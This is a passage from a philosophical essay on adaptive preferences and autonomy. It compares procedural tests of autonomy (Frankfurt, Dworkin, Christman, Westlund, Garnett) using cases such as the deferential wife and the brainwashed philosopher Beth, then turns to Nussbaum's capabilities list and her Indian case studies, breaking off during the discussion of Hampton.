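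Thalberg saw no justification for treating the higher attitudes as the more real part of a person. Friedman argued that the hierarchical view simply assumes an uncaused "true self" at the top, and Dworkin once used that phrase for a person's higher-order preferences. In 1986 Friedman proposed instead that desires of different orders should fit together, with no order having authority over the others. This avoids giving higher-order desires unexplained authority, but the wife's attitudes fit together very well, so she meets this condition too.

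Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether a person identifies with her higher-order desires, not what caused them. He thought her will could be free even if forces beyond her control determined her to have the will she wants. He also held that if someone deliberately made another person a willing addict, both that person and the addict could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would turn on the light. Neither is solely responsible, but both are fully responsible.

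This is plausible about blame, since everyone's attitudes have causes and that cannot excuse everyone. But even if the wife is fully responsible for her choices, her contentment, like the serf's, can still be poor evidence of how well her life is going, because her upbringing might have made her equally proud of serving a kind husband or a cruel one. Engineered approval raises the same difficulty. Anyone able to make people like their conditions could presumably also make them glad that they do, and a test based only on endorsement would not detect this.

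### Dworkin and the difference between hypnosis and teaching

Dworkin's early account tried to deal with this. He agreed that people must identify with their desires, a condition he called authenticity, but added procedural independence, which a person lacks if her endorsement results from influences that subvert her ability to reflect. She can meet this condition without making all her decisions herself. A nun who takes a vow of obedience after careful thought may be procedurally independent even though she then does what her superiors tell her.

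The wife's endorsement would fail this condition if a hypnotist had implanted her pride in serving her husband, but it would pass if a teacher had encouraged her to compare different kinds of marriage and she had come to admire the deferential kind. But most people acquire their deepest values by imitating their parents, enjoying praise, feeling ashamed when others disapprove, and hearing some arguments. To apply the condition to the wife, one needs to know what makes hypnosis subversive and teaching acceptable.

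Dworkin recognised that his account needed a principled way to draw this line, but he gave only clear examples on each side of it, and the obvious criteria all have problems. Requiring acceptable influences to work by giving reasons would rule out the way parents teach small children to be honest, which is mostly by example and habit, before the children can assess reasons. Garnett notes that people can acquire deferential values through the same ordinary education that gives them the rest of their fundamental values, so a rule strict enough to exclude the wife's upbringing might exclude nearly everyone's. Requiring acceptable influences to teach things that are true or good would make the test substantive. Colburn's idea that bad influences are those that must stay hidden is more promising, but the wife's parents may have told her openly what they were doing.

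It seems better to ask how an influence affects someone's ability to think. Good teaching leaves a pupil better able to question things, including what the teacher said. An upbringing could subvert reflection by leaving a girl able to question anything except her duty to defer. This test distinguishes hypnosis from teaching without ranking the values they produce, but the difference is one of degree, and many ordinary religious and patriotic upbringings would fall in the middle.

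By 1988, Dworkin no longer held that autonomy requires people to identify with the desires they act on. He defined it as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, the wife's satisfaction with her deference matters less than whether she could reconsider it.

It is hard to tell by watching the deferential wife whether she keeps her commitments because she has thought about them or because she cannot imagine revising them, since she would behave much the same either way. The philosopher Susan Babbitt suspects that even with full information, good reasoning and a vivid imagination, the wife would still choose deference, because servility has become part of how she sees herself. If so, she can reflect well in general, but her reflection will never change this commitment.

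An observer might learn more by helping her to think about alternatives. Diana Meyers, who understands autonomy as a set of skills including introspection and imagination, describes education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One invited the women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women from other cultures who shared their religion. If the wife still favoured deference after a similar programme, her preference would deserve more trust. But a critic could say that the programme had talked her into whatever she then believed, and answering the critic would again require distinguishing teaching from subversion.

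Dworkin's later definition also applies to people more than to preferences. It might show that the wife is autonomous in general, but not which of her preferences an observer should discount, since someone who can reconsider a desire may never have done so.

### Why keep the test neutral?

Defenders of procedural tests, also called content-neutral tests, have two main reasons for allowing that someone could autonomously prefer subservience.

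The first is respect for differences between people. Feminist critics had complained that philosophers modelled autonomy on the self-made man, who depends on nobody. A neutral test does not require anyone to value that independence. A woman who organises her life around her family, or keeps the customs she grew up with, can be as autonomous as one who rejects both. Meyers worries that tests with built-in values would leave autonomous people with fewer kinds of life to choose from.

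The other reason is that people can govern themselves and still make foolish or immoral choices. If every serious mistake counted as a loss of autonomy, others could overrule people in the name of their own freedom. Garnett adds that theorists who point to the content of the wife's values must explain why bad content amounts to a failure of self-government. The philosopher Sonya Charles proposes that false beliefs undermine autonomy when they lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. Garnett replies that if he believes he ought to sell himself into servitude tomorrow, he may not govern himself for long, but that is no reason to doubt that he governs himself today.

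*Autonomy and Orthonomy* disputes this separation. It questions why people would treat autonomy as a fundamental ideal if it were equally compatible with good and bad actions, and argues that autonomy depends on being able to respond to reasons. The wife could still meet this condition, since someone who is able to respond to reasons can still get them wrong.

The case for neutrality is strongest when the question is whether others may interfere. The wife's friends can agree with Hill that she values herself too little and still have no right to stop her from moving. The case is weaker when her approval is used as evidence that her life is going well, since her friends can look at how it is going without calling her choices any less her own.

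### Degrees of autonomy and being answerable

Friedman and Westlund both try to say more about people like the wife while keeping their tests neutral.

In her later work, Friedman holds that a choice is autonomous if it reflects what a person cares about most deeply. She considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Fear and pressure make the woman's choice less likely to reflect her deeper concerns, but Friedman thinks it still can. If it does, it passes the threshold for autonomy, though it is less autonomous than the choice of someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

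Treating autonomy as a matter of degree suits discounting, which also comes in degrees. Pressure on the woman makes her choices a less reliable sign of what she cares about, and a neutral test can lower her score for that reason. But if her score also drops simply because her norms devalue autonomy, the content of her values is counting against her, so Friedman's scale does not seem neutral above the threshold, though the threshold itself may be.

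Westlund asks whether people hold themselves answerable to others for the commitments that guide what they do. In her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she says that she was never strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self. For her, a motive belongs to a person because that person is prepared to answer for it. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and she counts as autonomous only the one who takes criticism seriously and responds to it, even though it doesn't convince her.

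The deferential wife would probably fail Westlund's test. If a friend asks why she should give up her home for her husband's job, she may answer that he wants to go. If the friend asks why that settles it, she may only be able to repeat what her husband thinks. Another wife with the same way of life might explain why she values it and say what would change her mind. Unlike Frankfurt's test, Westlund's distinguishes these two women, and it uses something others can observe in conversation. The second wife's reasons are also useful as evidence. If she says she will easily make friends in the new city, her friend can find out later whether she has.

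Some people will fail Westlund's test for the wrong reasons. A shy woman may have thought hard about her marriage but hate discussing it. Westlund says that autonomous people respond to challenges "in one way or another", which could include her, but accepting more kinds of response makes silence less informative to an observer. Paul Benson doubts that the test is neutral, because people who hold themselves answerable have to apply some standard of conduct to themselves.

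A more serious problem is that people who have thoroughly absorbed oppressive norms often defend them confidently and articulately. If the wife's parents had taught her the arguments for deference along with the habit, she might answer all her friend's questions thoughtfully. Her deference would then count as her own under Westlund's test, even if her parents had made sure she never took any other way of life seriously.

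## The brainwashed philosopher: tests that ask how a desire arose

Ann and Beth teach philosophy in the same department. Ann works hard at everything the job involves. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, so she does only as much teaching, research and committee work as she has to. Their dean wants Beth to do more, and sends a team of psychologists and neuroscientists to find out what drives Ann and to brainwash Beth into being like her. The team concludes that Ann works so hard because of her unusual ranking of values. They secretly implant the same ranking in Beth and erase the values that competed with it. Beth now loves her work, and if she thinks about her new life, she approves of it as firmly as Ann approves of hers.

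Alfred Mele devised this case in the 1990s, and *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* presents Matt King's version of it. Many people feel that Beth's devotion is less her own than Ann's is. But a test that considers only present attitudes cannot distinguish the two women, because their attitudes are the same. Both would pass Frankfurt's test. Both would also satisfy Friedman's proposal that a person's desires should fit together, since the team copied a coherent set of values. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, made this objection to Friedman and added that brainwashers could manipulate someone's entire life as coherently as a single set of desires.

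Beth's case may seem troubling only because long hours may be bad for her. In an interview with the Social Trends Institute, Mele describes a similar case in which the result is good. Two fathers each take out a huge loan to send a daughter to an Ivy League university. George developed admirable values as a parent over many years. Manny cared little about his daughter until last night, when alien scientists replaced his values with ones that match George's. Mele thinks that George deserves credit for his decision and Manny does not, although Manny's new values are better than his old ones. A substantive test would find nothing wrong with Manny's concern for his daughter, so anyone who distrusts it must be objecting to how it arose.

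### Resisting a desire as it develops

Christman proposed to examine a desire's origins directly. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his 1991 conditions. Under these conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Factors that inhibit self-reflection must not explain her actual or hypothetical lack of resistance. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

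Christman's condition of minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs not be manifestly inconsistent and that her desires be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. It does not require her to want what there is objectively good reason to want. Christman argues that such a requirement would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgements that real people make.

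Suppose Ann came to love philosophy gradually. She enjoyed her first seminars, liked it when people praised her papers and began to give up her evenings to work. If she noticed this happening and did not mind, she did not resist it. If she never noticed, we have to imagine that she had, and nothing in the story suggests that she would have resisted. She could reflect normally throughout, her beliefs are consistent, and she is not fooling herself, so her devotion to philosophy passes the test.

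Beth could not attend to the process because the dean's team hid it from her, so the verdict depends on what she would have done if she had known. A woman who preferred her other pursuits would surely have tried to stop people from erasing them, and Beth's devotion therefore fails the test. The rationality condition alone would not have ruled it out, since Beth's beliefs are as consistent as Ann's.

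This result depends on consulting the old Beth, since a Beth who discovered the procedure only when it was nearly finished might have been glad to see it through. It also depends on what the old Beth was like. If she was ashamed of her laziness and would have welcomed the help, her new devotion passes the test even though nobody asked her. Christman's general view supports this verdict. He writes that, for any process a critic says subverts autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way, and for her the process would be a means of governing herself. This seems right about a person who asked for the procedure but less convincing about one who merely would have agreed to it. A patient's willingness to have an operation does not excuse a surgeon who operates without asking her when she is conscious and could have answered.

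Mele noticed that Christman required rationality only in a person's reflection on how a desire developed. Someone might acquire a desire sensibly at twenty and still have it at fifty, when it makes no sense given her other beliefs. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too, which Mele called a step in a promising direction.

Mele also discusses a sprinter waiting to start a race. A shout gives her a brief, weak desire not to run, but because of earlier pranks she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, and she runs. Mele doesn't see how the stray desire makes her any less autonomous. She might be less autonomous, he says, if she judged it best not to run and could not control her desire to start. A good history would then do little for her autonomy, so a test based only on history would overlook her lack of control.

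Beth once had other preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul Benson's description of a student who may never have had any. She is eighteen, does well at college, has many friends and leads an active life, yet she regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. One plausible explanation is that she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms, which tie a woman's worth to her appearance.

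If she grew up with these ideals, she probably would not have resisted them as they took hold. By the time she was old enough to examine her wish to be prettier, she was already judging herself by the standard that produced it. Her desire passes the test that Beth's fails, although the ideals seem to do her more harm than a love of philosophy does Beth. Christman could reply that the ideals inhibit her reflection, but she thinks well about most things, and if absorbing a standard from one's surroundings is enough to inhibit reflection, nearly every upbringing inhibits it.

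The difference between the student and Beth matters for procedural tests in general. Rodríguez Apólito (2020), in *Limiting Heteronomy*, argues that existing procedural models are typically suited to isolated cases of manipulation or coercion. Racism and sexism affect a person's whole development, and Christman's model cannot call that person's settled character and values into question. Rodríguez Apólito would keep a revised procedural test for forms of oppression that people can limit by examining themselves. She would use a substantive standard where oppression has crushed people or left them powerless.

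### Feeling alienated from a desire now

The 1991 test also discounts some desires that it shouldn't. A boy who fought his parents over every hour of piano practice may grow up to love playing. He resisted the process that led to this love, yet few people would deny that it is his own.

By the time of *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman had stopped relying on resistance and instead asked whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she understood how she came to hold it. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes his conditions, which apply to basic values and commitments. A person must be competent to form intentions and act on them, and generally able to reflect critically on what moves her. A further condition is that she would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate account of its history.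 Alienation here means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Finally, nothing may distort this imagined reflection. Christman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy.

The pianist now passes the test, because he can resent the way his parents treated him and still be happy to play. Christman explains in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the test is how a person regards the trait given its origins, not how she regards the origins themselves. Someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out.

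Alienation in Christman's sense is partly an emotion. A person alienated from a trait feels bad about it, feels constrained by it as if by an external force, and wants to reject it. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that she remains devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Avoiding alienation is easier than achieving Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, since people can accept their inner conflicts with some irony. But Christman thinks the capacity to reflect, which is all the reflection Dworkin's later view requires, is not enough, because someone who never uses it may keep acting on traits she would reject if she did.

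Christman's ban on distorted reflection excludes any influence that guarantees a particular result. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach her own conclusions.

Ann again passes the test with little trouble. If she learned that she works so hard because a teacher she admired once praised her for it, she might wince, but she would probably not want to stop.

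Beth's reaction is harder to predict. On hearing what the dean did, she might feel sick, see her enthusiasm as the dean's, and want her old life back. Her devotion would then fail the test, like the revolutionary's. But she might also be furious with the dean and still love philosophy. Much like the person with the restrictive upbringing, she could say that what happened to her was an outrage but that she would not go back. This reaction seems more likely, since the team erased the values that would have led her to object. Her life story has a sudden break, but so does a religious convert's.

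The verdict then depends on whether the brainwashing distorted her reflection. If the team gave her values that guaranteed she would approve of them on reflection, it did, and her devotion fails the test after all. That is probably the right verdict, but it does not depend on her feelings. Quante makes a similar point about people who feel no alienation when an observer thinks they should. If the observer blames some disturbing factor, the ban on distortion decides the case. Christman also has to ensure that the ban does not disqualify Ann. Her reflection, like everyone's, starts from values she already holds, and these make it nearly certain that she will approve of her work.

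Benson's student could pass or fail this test. Some young women come to resent the hold that ideals of beauty have on them, and their desires would fail. Another might learn exactly how the fashion industry shaped her and feel only that she still looks wrong, in which case her desire would pass.

Reflection can also alienate people from desires that seem to be their own. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is clearly in love with his cousin Sue but feels bound to his estranged wife. He breaks into cold sweats at the thought of Sue leaving. When he reflects, he tells himself that this is only a friend's concern, and he grows alienated from his real emotions. A test based on non-alienation might discount his love for Sue, when it would be better to discount his reflection.

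### How much alienation is too much?

Quante complains that Christman never settles how much alienation a person can feel towards a value and still hold it autonomously. At times Christman seems to exclude only deep alienation, which leaves a person unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. Few people are in that state, so almost any value would pass, including many that their holders dislike. But if milder alienation is enough to fail, a lawyer who wishes she cared less about money would fail the test, which would then be about as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement Christman wanted to avoid.

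Quante adds that judging one's own trait harshly is itself an exercise of autonomy. The lawyer seems to govern herself when she criticises her own greed. In his view, deep alienation undermines autonomy through its effects, such as leaving a person unable to act, and not through the negative judgement alone.

He would have others presume that a person is autonomous, rather than require the person to meet a list of conditions. They should examine that presumption only when someone gives sufficient reason to doubt it. Beth's brainwashing is an obvious reason, but someone has to discover it first, and until then the presumption shields what the dean did from scrutiny. With Benson's student, there may be nothing left to discover, because everyone already knows about the fashion industry. People disagree about whether its influence is a reason for doubt.

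### Does history matter in itself?

Some philosophers doubt that a person's history matters if her present state is the same. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, argues that their view is still defensible. He is writing about free will and moral responsibility in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people in such a world can still act freely. Their opponents use cases like Beth's to argue that a manipulated person does not act freely, and that there is no relevant difference between her and someone who acquired the same values through ordinary causes. They conclude that nobody in such a world acts freely.

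McKenna calls a compatibilist's reply soft-line if it points to a relevant difference between the two people, such as their histories, and hard-line if it insists that the manipulated person acts freely. He favours the hard line wherever possible, though he admits that it goes against a strong intuition.

He illustrates the intuition with a passage by the philosopher Robert Kane about Walden Two, a fictional community invented by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its founder has conditioned its residents since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted and satisfied with themselves, nobody coerces or punishes them, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. Kane says their wills are not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes. A defender of the hard line can reply that nobody creates her own purposes from nothing, and that Ann,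 for example, did not choose to be the sort of child who would enjoy arguments.

Beth cannot drop her new values at will, but this hardly sets her apart either. McKenna thinks that most people cannot drop theirs at will. He says, for example, that how much he values his wife's welfare right now is not up to him.

He also uses the example of Suzie Instant, who comes into existence as a copy of a normal adult, with many false beliefs about her past. If she can act freely on her first day, freedom does not require any particular history. It would then be like weight, which a person can have whatever her past. On the opposing view, freedom is more like sunburn, because a burn that looks the same is not sunburn unless the sun caused it.

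Suzie's creator took nothing away from her, whereas the dean's team destroyed values that Beth already had. This difference might be relevant, since someone who thinks that history matters could accept that Suzie is free and deny that Beth is. They would require that nobody has interfered with a person in certain ways, and Suzie meets this requirement because she has no past in which anyone could have.

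Even if McKenna is right about freedom, a person's history still affects how strongly her approval of her life counts as evidence that it is going well. Beth's enthusiasm on the first morning, like the serf's contentment, is no evidence of this. Ann's enthusiasm is better evidence if it has lasted twenty years, because she has had many chances to discover that the work was making her ill or lonely.

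Beth's approval can also become trustworthy with time. If the team left her able to notice problems, and she still loves the job after ten years, her opinion of it may be about as trustworthy as Ann's, though that would not excuse the dean.

### Subjection to another person's will

Garnett thinks the problem in manipulation cases is the relation between the manipulator and the victim. Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* describes a kind of freedom that consists in not being subject to foreign wills. Suppose one person gets another to do something by shaping her motives. She is not subject to his will if she can understand what he intends and how he means to achieve it, and would not repudiate his intention if she knew of it. Her failure to repudiate it must not itself result from subjection to a foreign will.

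On this view, whether an influence works by giving reasons does not determine whether it is acceptable or subversive. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will. But a religious fundamentalist is subject to a foreign will if someone undermines her faith by forcing her to listen to good atheist arguments, because she cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence.

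The degree of subjection increases with how strongly the person would repudiate the influence, how much the influence raises the probability that she will act as intended, and how specific the intention is. Garnett uses probability and specificity to distinguish indoctrination from education, which he illustrates with two imaginary schools. Teachers at Indoctrination High instil a fixed set of beliefs that no new evidence can shake. They intend their pupils to believe exactly those things and can be almost sure they will. Teachers at Enlightened College present what they teach as provisional and train pupils to criticise it. They want their pupils to believe whatever is true, and cannot reliably predict what that will be.

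By these measures, Beth is far more subject to the dean's will than Ann is to any of her old teachers'. The old Beth would have strongly rejected the plan, the procedure was very likely to work, and the dean had a fairly exact idea of how she should behave. If the new Beth approves of the plan, her approval does not count, because the dean's team produced it.

Garnett can also explain what is wrong when a manipulator does no damage to the victim's ability to think. He discusses Mele's story of Diana, a supremely intelligent being who assembles a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man called Ernie. She knows that thirty years later Ernie will deliberate rationally and decide to do exactly what she wants. Ordinary indoctrinators have to make people's attitudes rigid because they cannot foresee what an open mind will do. Diana can, so she can leave Ernie able to revise his views in ways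 she has already predicted. Ernie could consider any question, and he might well pass both of Christman's tests. Yet Garnett counts him as no less subject to a foreign will than a graduate of Indoctrination High.

But a person can be subject to a foreign will only if someone has that will. Suppose lightning, rather than the dean, had rearranged Beth's brain and left her with the same values. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe natural-force cases like this as the typical problem for views that focus on the manipulator. The main rival views focus on whether the influence bypassed the person's capacities for assessing and changing her values, which lightning could do too. Garnett could say that the lightning leaves Beth free in his sense and that something else has gone wrong, since he doesn't think that independence from other people's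 wills is the only value. That reply is consistent, but Beth's enthusiasm would be just as poor a guide to her welfare as if the dean had caused it.

Benson's student is a more ordinary example of the same problem. Advertisers want to sell her cosmetics, but perhaps nobody intends her to feel worthless, and she may have picked up the ideals largely from friends and relatives who share them. Garnett's account therefore fits approval that someone has engineered, even across a whole civilization, better than approval that people absorb from one another without anyone planning it.

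### The influence may set the reaction

Christman and Garnett both rely on how a person would react to an influence if she knew about it, so they have to decide which version of her to imagine. The old Beth is a good judge of the dean's plan because the team had not yet changed her, whereas the brainwashing may have shaped any answer the present Beth gives. But somebody raised from birth to approve of her life has no earlier self to consult.

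We could also imagine a version of Beth who reflects without distortion, but Quante sees a dilemma. If she judges by her own psychology, her verdict may reflect what the team did to it. If she judges by general assumptions, which he thinks would probably include assumptions about human needs, the verdict no longer depends on her personality and history, and the test is close to a substantive one.

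Christman saw part of the difficulty in 1991, when he objected to Robert Young's proposal that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning how their socialisation produced it. Christman replied that conditioning might be strong enough to control what they identify with even after they learn the desire's source. Conditioning could also control whether they feel alienated from the desire. Christman's ban on distorted reflection helps when there is independent evidence of distortion, such as drugs or threats. But if the only evidence is that someone approves of something she ought to reject, an observer must already know what she ought to reject.

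The philosopher Mirja Pérez de Calleja argues that a subtle kind of indoctrination can pass all the main accounts of autonomy. To see how this could happen, imagine parents who never forbid a question and answer each one patiently, but who respond warmly to some of their daughter's conclusions and with a brief, sad silence to others. She grows up able to discuss anything, but she feels ashamed when she imagines leaving the family's way of life and peaceful when she imagines staying. If she learned how she came to feel this way, she would probably consult those same feelings in deciding what to do, and they would incline her to stay. Her beliefs are consistent, nobody has threatened her, and her parents may not have meant to influence her.

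Telling people how they came to approve of something is still useful, because some reactions are informative. If Beth recoils when she hears about the dean, she is reacting against what the team tried to produce, and an observer has good reason to discount her earlier enthusiasm. If she shrugs, philosophy may suit her, or the team may have shaped this reaction too. To find out which, the observer would need evidence that the team could not have altered, such as an old diary, friends who remember what she used to care about, or a doctor's report on what the long hours are doing to her.

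## Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh: Nussbaum's list of capabilities

Nussbaum lists things that everyone should have the opportunity to do or be, and her test gives no weight to a habitual preference for going without them. The test doesn't require knowing how someone came to have that preference, just as a doctor can tell that a woman is malnourished without knowing how she came to think she was well. Most of Nussbaum's standards are harder to establish than malnutrition, though, since no medical examination could show that women should be able to own land. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she explains the test through the stories of women she met in India.

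### Three cases of acceptance

Vasanti lived in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, with a husband who gambled, drank and beat her. When he ran out of drinking money, he had a vasectomy because the local government paid men to have one, so she had no children. She stayed with him for years. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she seems to have regarded it as something wives have to put up with, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and earned her living by sewing, with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), which offers poor women credit, education and a union. She later helped other women report violent husbands to the police.

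Jayamma carried 500 to 700 bricks a day on her head at a kiln in Kerala for about forty-five years. Men did this work for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and paid up to twice as much. Her employers never promoted women or let them learn these skills. At home, her husband spent his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out, while she supported the children and did the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest about any of this and did not seem to think anyone was wronging her.

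In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. They did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy, because they had never known anything else. After the programme, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. They began to protest before they were in decent health, so a survey measuring only their satisfaction might have suggested that the programme had made them worse off.

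Nussbaum thinks Vasanti had adapted least. Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad and only had to learn that it was also unjust, whereas the women in Andhra Pradesh had to learn both.

Jayamma is harder to classify. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to the same book, Nussbaum says that Jayamma felt she had a bad deal but saw no way to change it. Someone who thinks this has stopped complaining but has not come to approve of her situation. If Jayamma would have called her pay unfair when asked, an observer would not need to discount her preference, only to avoid mistaking her silence for a preference for that pay.

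Nussbaum uses Mill's *The Subjection of Women* to explain how people come to accept such treatment. Mill compared men and women to feudal lords and vassals, who also grew used to their places. Lords could rely on force, but Mill thought most men wanted affection as well as obedience, "not a forced slave but a willing one". So they educated girls from their earliest years to believe that a good woman submits. Mill argued that this training also shaped sexual desire, so that men found submissiveness attractive and women believed they had to be submissive to attract men.

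If Mill is right, the people who benefited from women's position partly engineered women's approval of it. Although he was a utilitarian, he did not conclude that this approval made their position acceptable. Nussbaum points out that he criticised the arrangement by appealing to liberty and equality.

### Ten capabilities and a rule

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, lists ten central capabilities, or real opportunities:

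1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being healthy, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind freely, with the help of an adequate education.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear blighting one's emotional development.
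6. Practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to live.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about other people, and having them treat one as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and being able to own property and seek work on equal terms with others.

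Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to an adequate level of all ten capabilities, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a government that persecutes people for their religion cannot compensate them with food.

Nussbaum chooses the items by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She does not include every natural capacity, since people also have a natural capacity for cruelty, and nobody thinks a society should develop it. She also leaves out harmless but unimportant abilities, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. Nussbaum (2014) explains that looking at lives that lack an item, such as those damaged by sexual violence, often shows why it matters.

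Nussbaum uses the list to decide which preferences to discount. When a society chooses its basic principles, a habituated preference not to have a listed capability does not count, but an equally habituated preference to have it does. Suppose one woman grew up where women vote and another where they do not, and each prefers what she is used to without having thought about it. Nussbaum's rule counts the first woman's preference in favour of votes for women and disregards the second woman's preference against them.

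A test that considered only how the preferences arose would have to treat the two women alike. Nussbaum can treat them differently because she thinks political participation is important in itself. Habit may explain why the second woman does not want a vote, but Nussbaum sets that preference aside because the woman is entitled to one. This fits Dorsey's view that adaptation is not the real fault with such preferences.

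The rule does not cover a woman who has thought hard about voting and decided against it. But Nussbaum says that what belongs on the list should depend on the quality of the arguments, not on how many people support them. So this woman could argue that political participation is less important than it seems, but her preference alone would not remove it from the list.

It is less obvious why the first woman's preference should count. If habit makes a preference poor evidence, her wish to vote is poor evidence that voting is good. Nussbaum could reply that people's desires also deserve some weight out of respect for the people who have them. But the second woman deserves respect too, and Nussbaum respects her in a different way, by leaving her free not to vote.

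### Opportunities, not outcomes

Sen's example of fasting shows why the goal is capability. Someone who fasts and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could eat if she wanted to. On this view, the kiln's better jobs should be open to women, but Jayamma may still prefer to carry bricks.

Some defenders of the capability approach, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, think governments should sometimes push people into healthy ways of living. Nussbaum disagrees because she places a high value on choice, though she accepts compulsory schooling for children, who need it to have choices later. She also makes an exception for dignity. If a government gave each citizen a penny and humiliated anyone who did not hand it back in exchange for respectful treatment, people would have the opportunity to be respected, but she thinks a government must treat people respectfully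 whether or not they choose it.

Opportunities are hard to observe. A woman who never speaks at public meetings may be unable to, or may prefer to spend her time on other things, and a legal right to speak does not show that she is able to. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, such as skill and confidence, from combined capabilities, which also require social conditions that allow people to use them. The items on her list are combined capabilities, so a woman whose upbringing has left her unable to speak up lacks one, even if the law protects her speech. SEWA's training for future leaders spends most of its first day getting each woman to look straight at the group leader and say her own name.

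This makes the list more realistic, but it also brings back a difficulty from the procedural tests. The deferential wife has the capability of practical reason only if she can question her duty to serve, and an observer cannot determine from a list of goods whether she can.

### Between subjective welfarism and platonism

Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. One of them, subjective welfarism, treats all existing preferences as equal and bases social choices on some aggregate of them. It appeals because it respects what people actually want. But it implies that if Jayamma accepts an unjust wage, there is no reason to change it, and that if the women of Andhra Pradesh do not ask for clean water, they do not need it.

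Nussbaum uses "platonism" for the view that people's desires play no part in showing that something is good, though she does not insist that Plato held it. Platonists care about justice and know how easily power distorts what people want. But it would not matter to them that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and did not want to return to their old lives. Nussbaum thinks this ignores what people have learned from experience.

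Nussbaum's own view rests mainly on the argument about human dignity, but desire also gives it some support. A defender of procedural tests might say that she has skipped a simpler solution, which is to keep people's preferences as the standard and correct the ones that formed badly, without using a list.

### Does a good procedure turn into a list?

Nussbaum argues that a purely procedural test cannot work, because any acceptable procedure would contain so many values that it would in effect be a substantive test. She begins with the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed counting people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

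Vasanti was afraid of her husband and of how she would survive without him, and such fear seems unlikely to help anyone choose rationally. Jayamma was used to men controlling the family's money. To correct for these influences, Harsanyi would have to imagine the women free from fear and hierarchy and confident of their own worth. Nussbaum thinks he would then be relying on values his theory was supposed to do without. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice, even when they were among people's true preferences, because he regarded everyone as part of one moral community.

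She makes the same point using the example of videos that SEWA's members film and show to one another. Poor women watch women like themselves working as health workers, and become confident that they could learn to do the same. But a video could also teach women to stay indoors or to believe that they deserve abuse. People regard the first change as a correction and the second as damage because they already think self-respect is good.

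The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of the test. In his "cognitive psychotherapy", a person reflects repeatedly on the facts, without praise, punishment or pressure from authority, and the desires that survive are rational. Brandt expected this to remove an aversion to collecting rubbish or to marrying someone of another race, since people get these aversions from their culture, not from experience. Nussbaum replies that people may also need their culture to teach them to hate cruelty and love free speech. A process that removed everything culture had taught would remove too much, and Brandt would need values to decide what to keep.

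These examples show that a procedure without values is unlikely to give acceptable results, but they do not yet show that a procedure with values must become a list of capabilities. A fair trial reflects the value of giving the accused a hearing, but that value does not determine the verdict. Similarly, requiring that Vasanti decide without fear does not determine what she will decide.

Nussbaum therefore tests her argument on the strongest feminist procedure she knows, from Jean Hampton's essay "Feminist Contractarianism". Contractarians judge an arrangement by whether people could agree to it under suitable conditions. Hampton applied this idea to personal relationships to detect cases where one person exploits another's willingness to love and care. She rejected Hobbes's version because it makes respect for people depend on whether others happen to feel something for them. In her own version,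 which draws on Kant, everyone has equal worth, one person's gain cannot cancel out another's loss, and each person's legitimate interests count.

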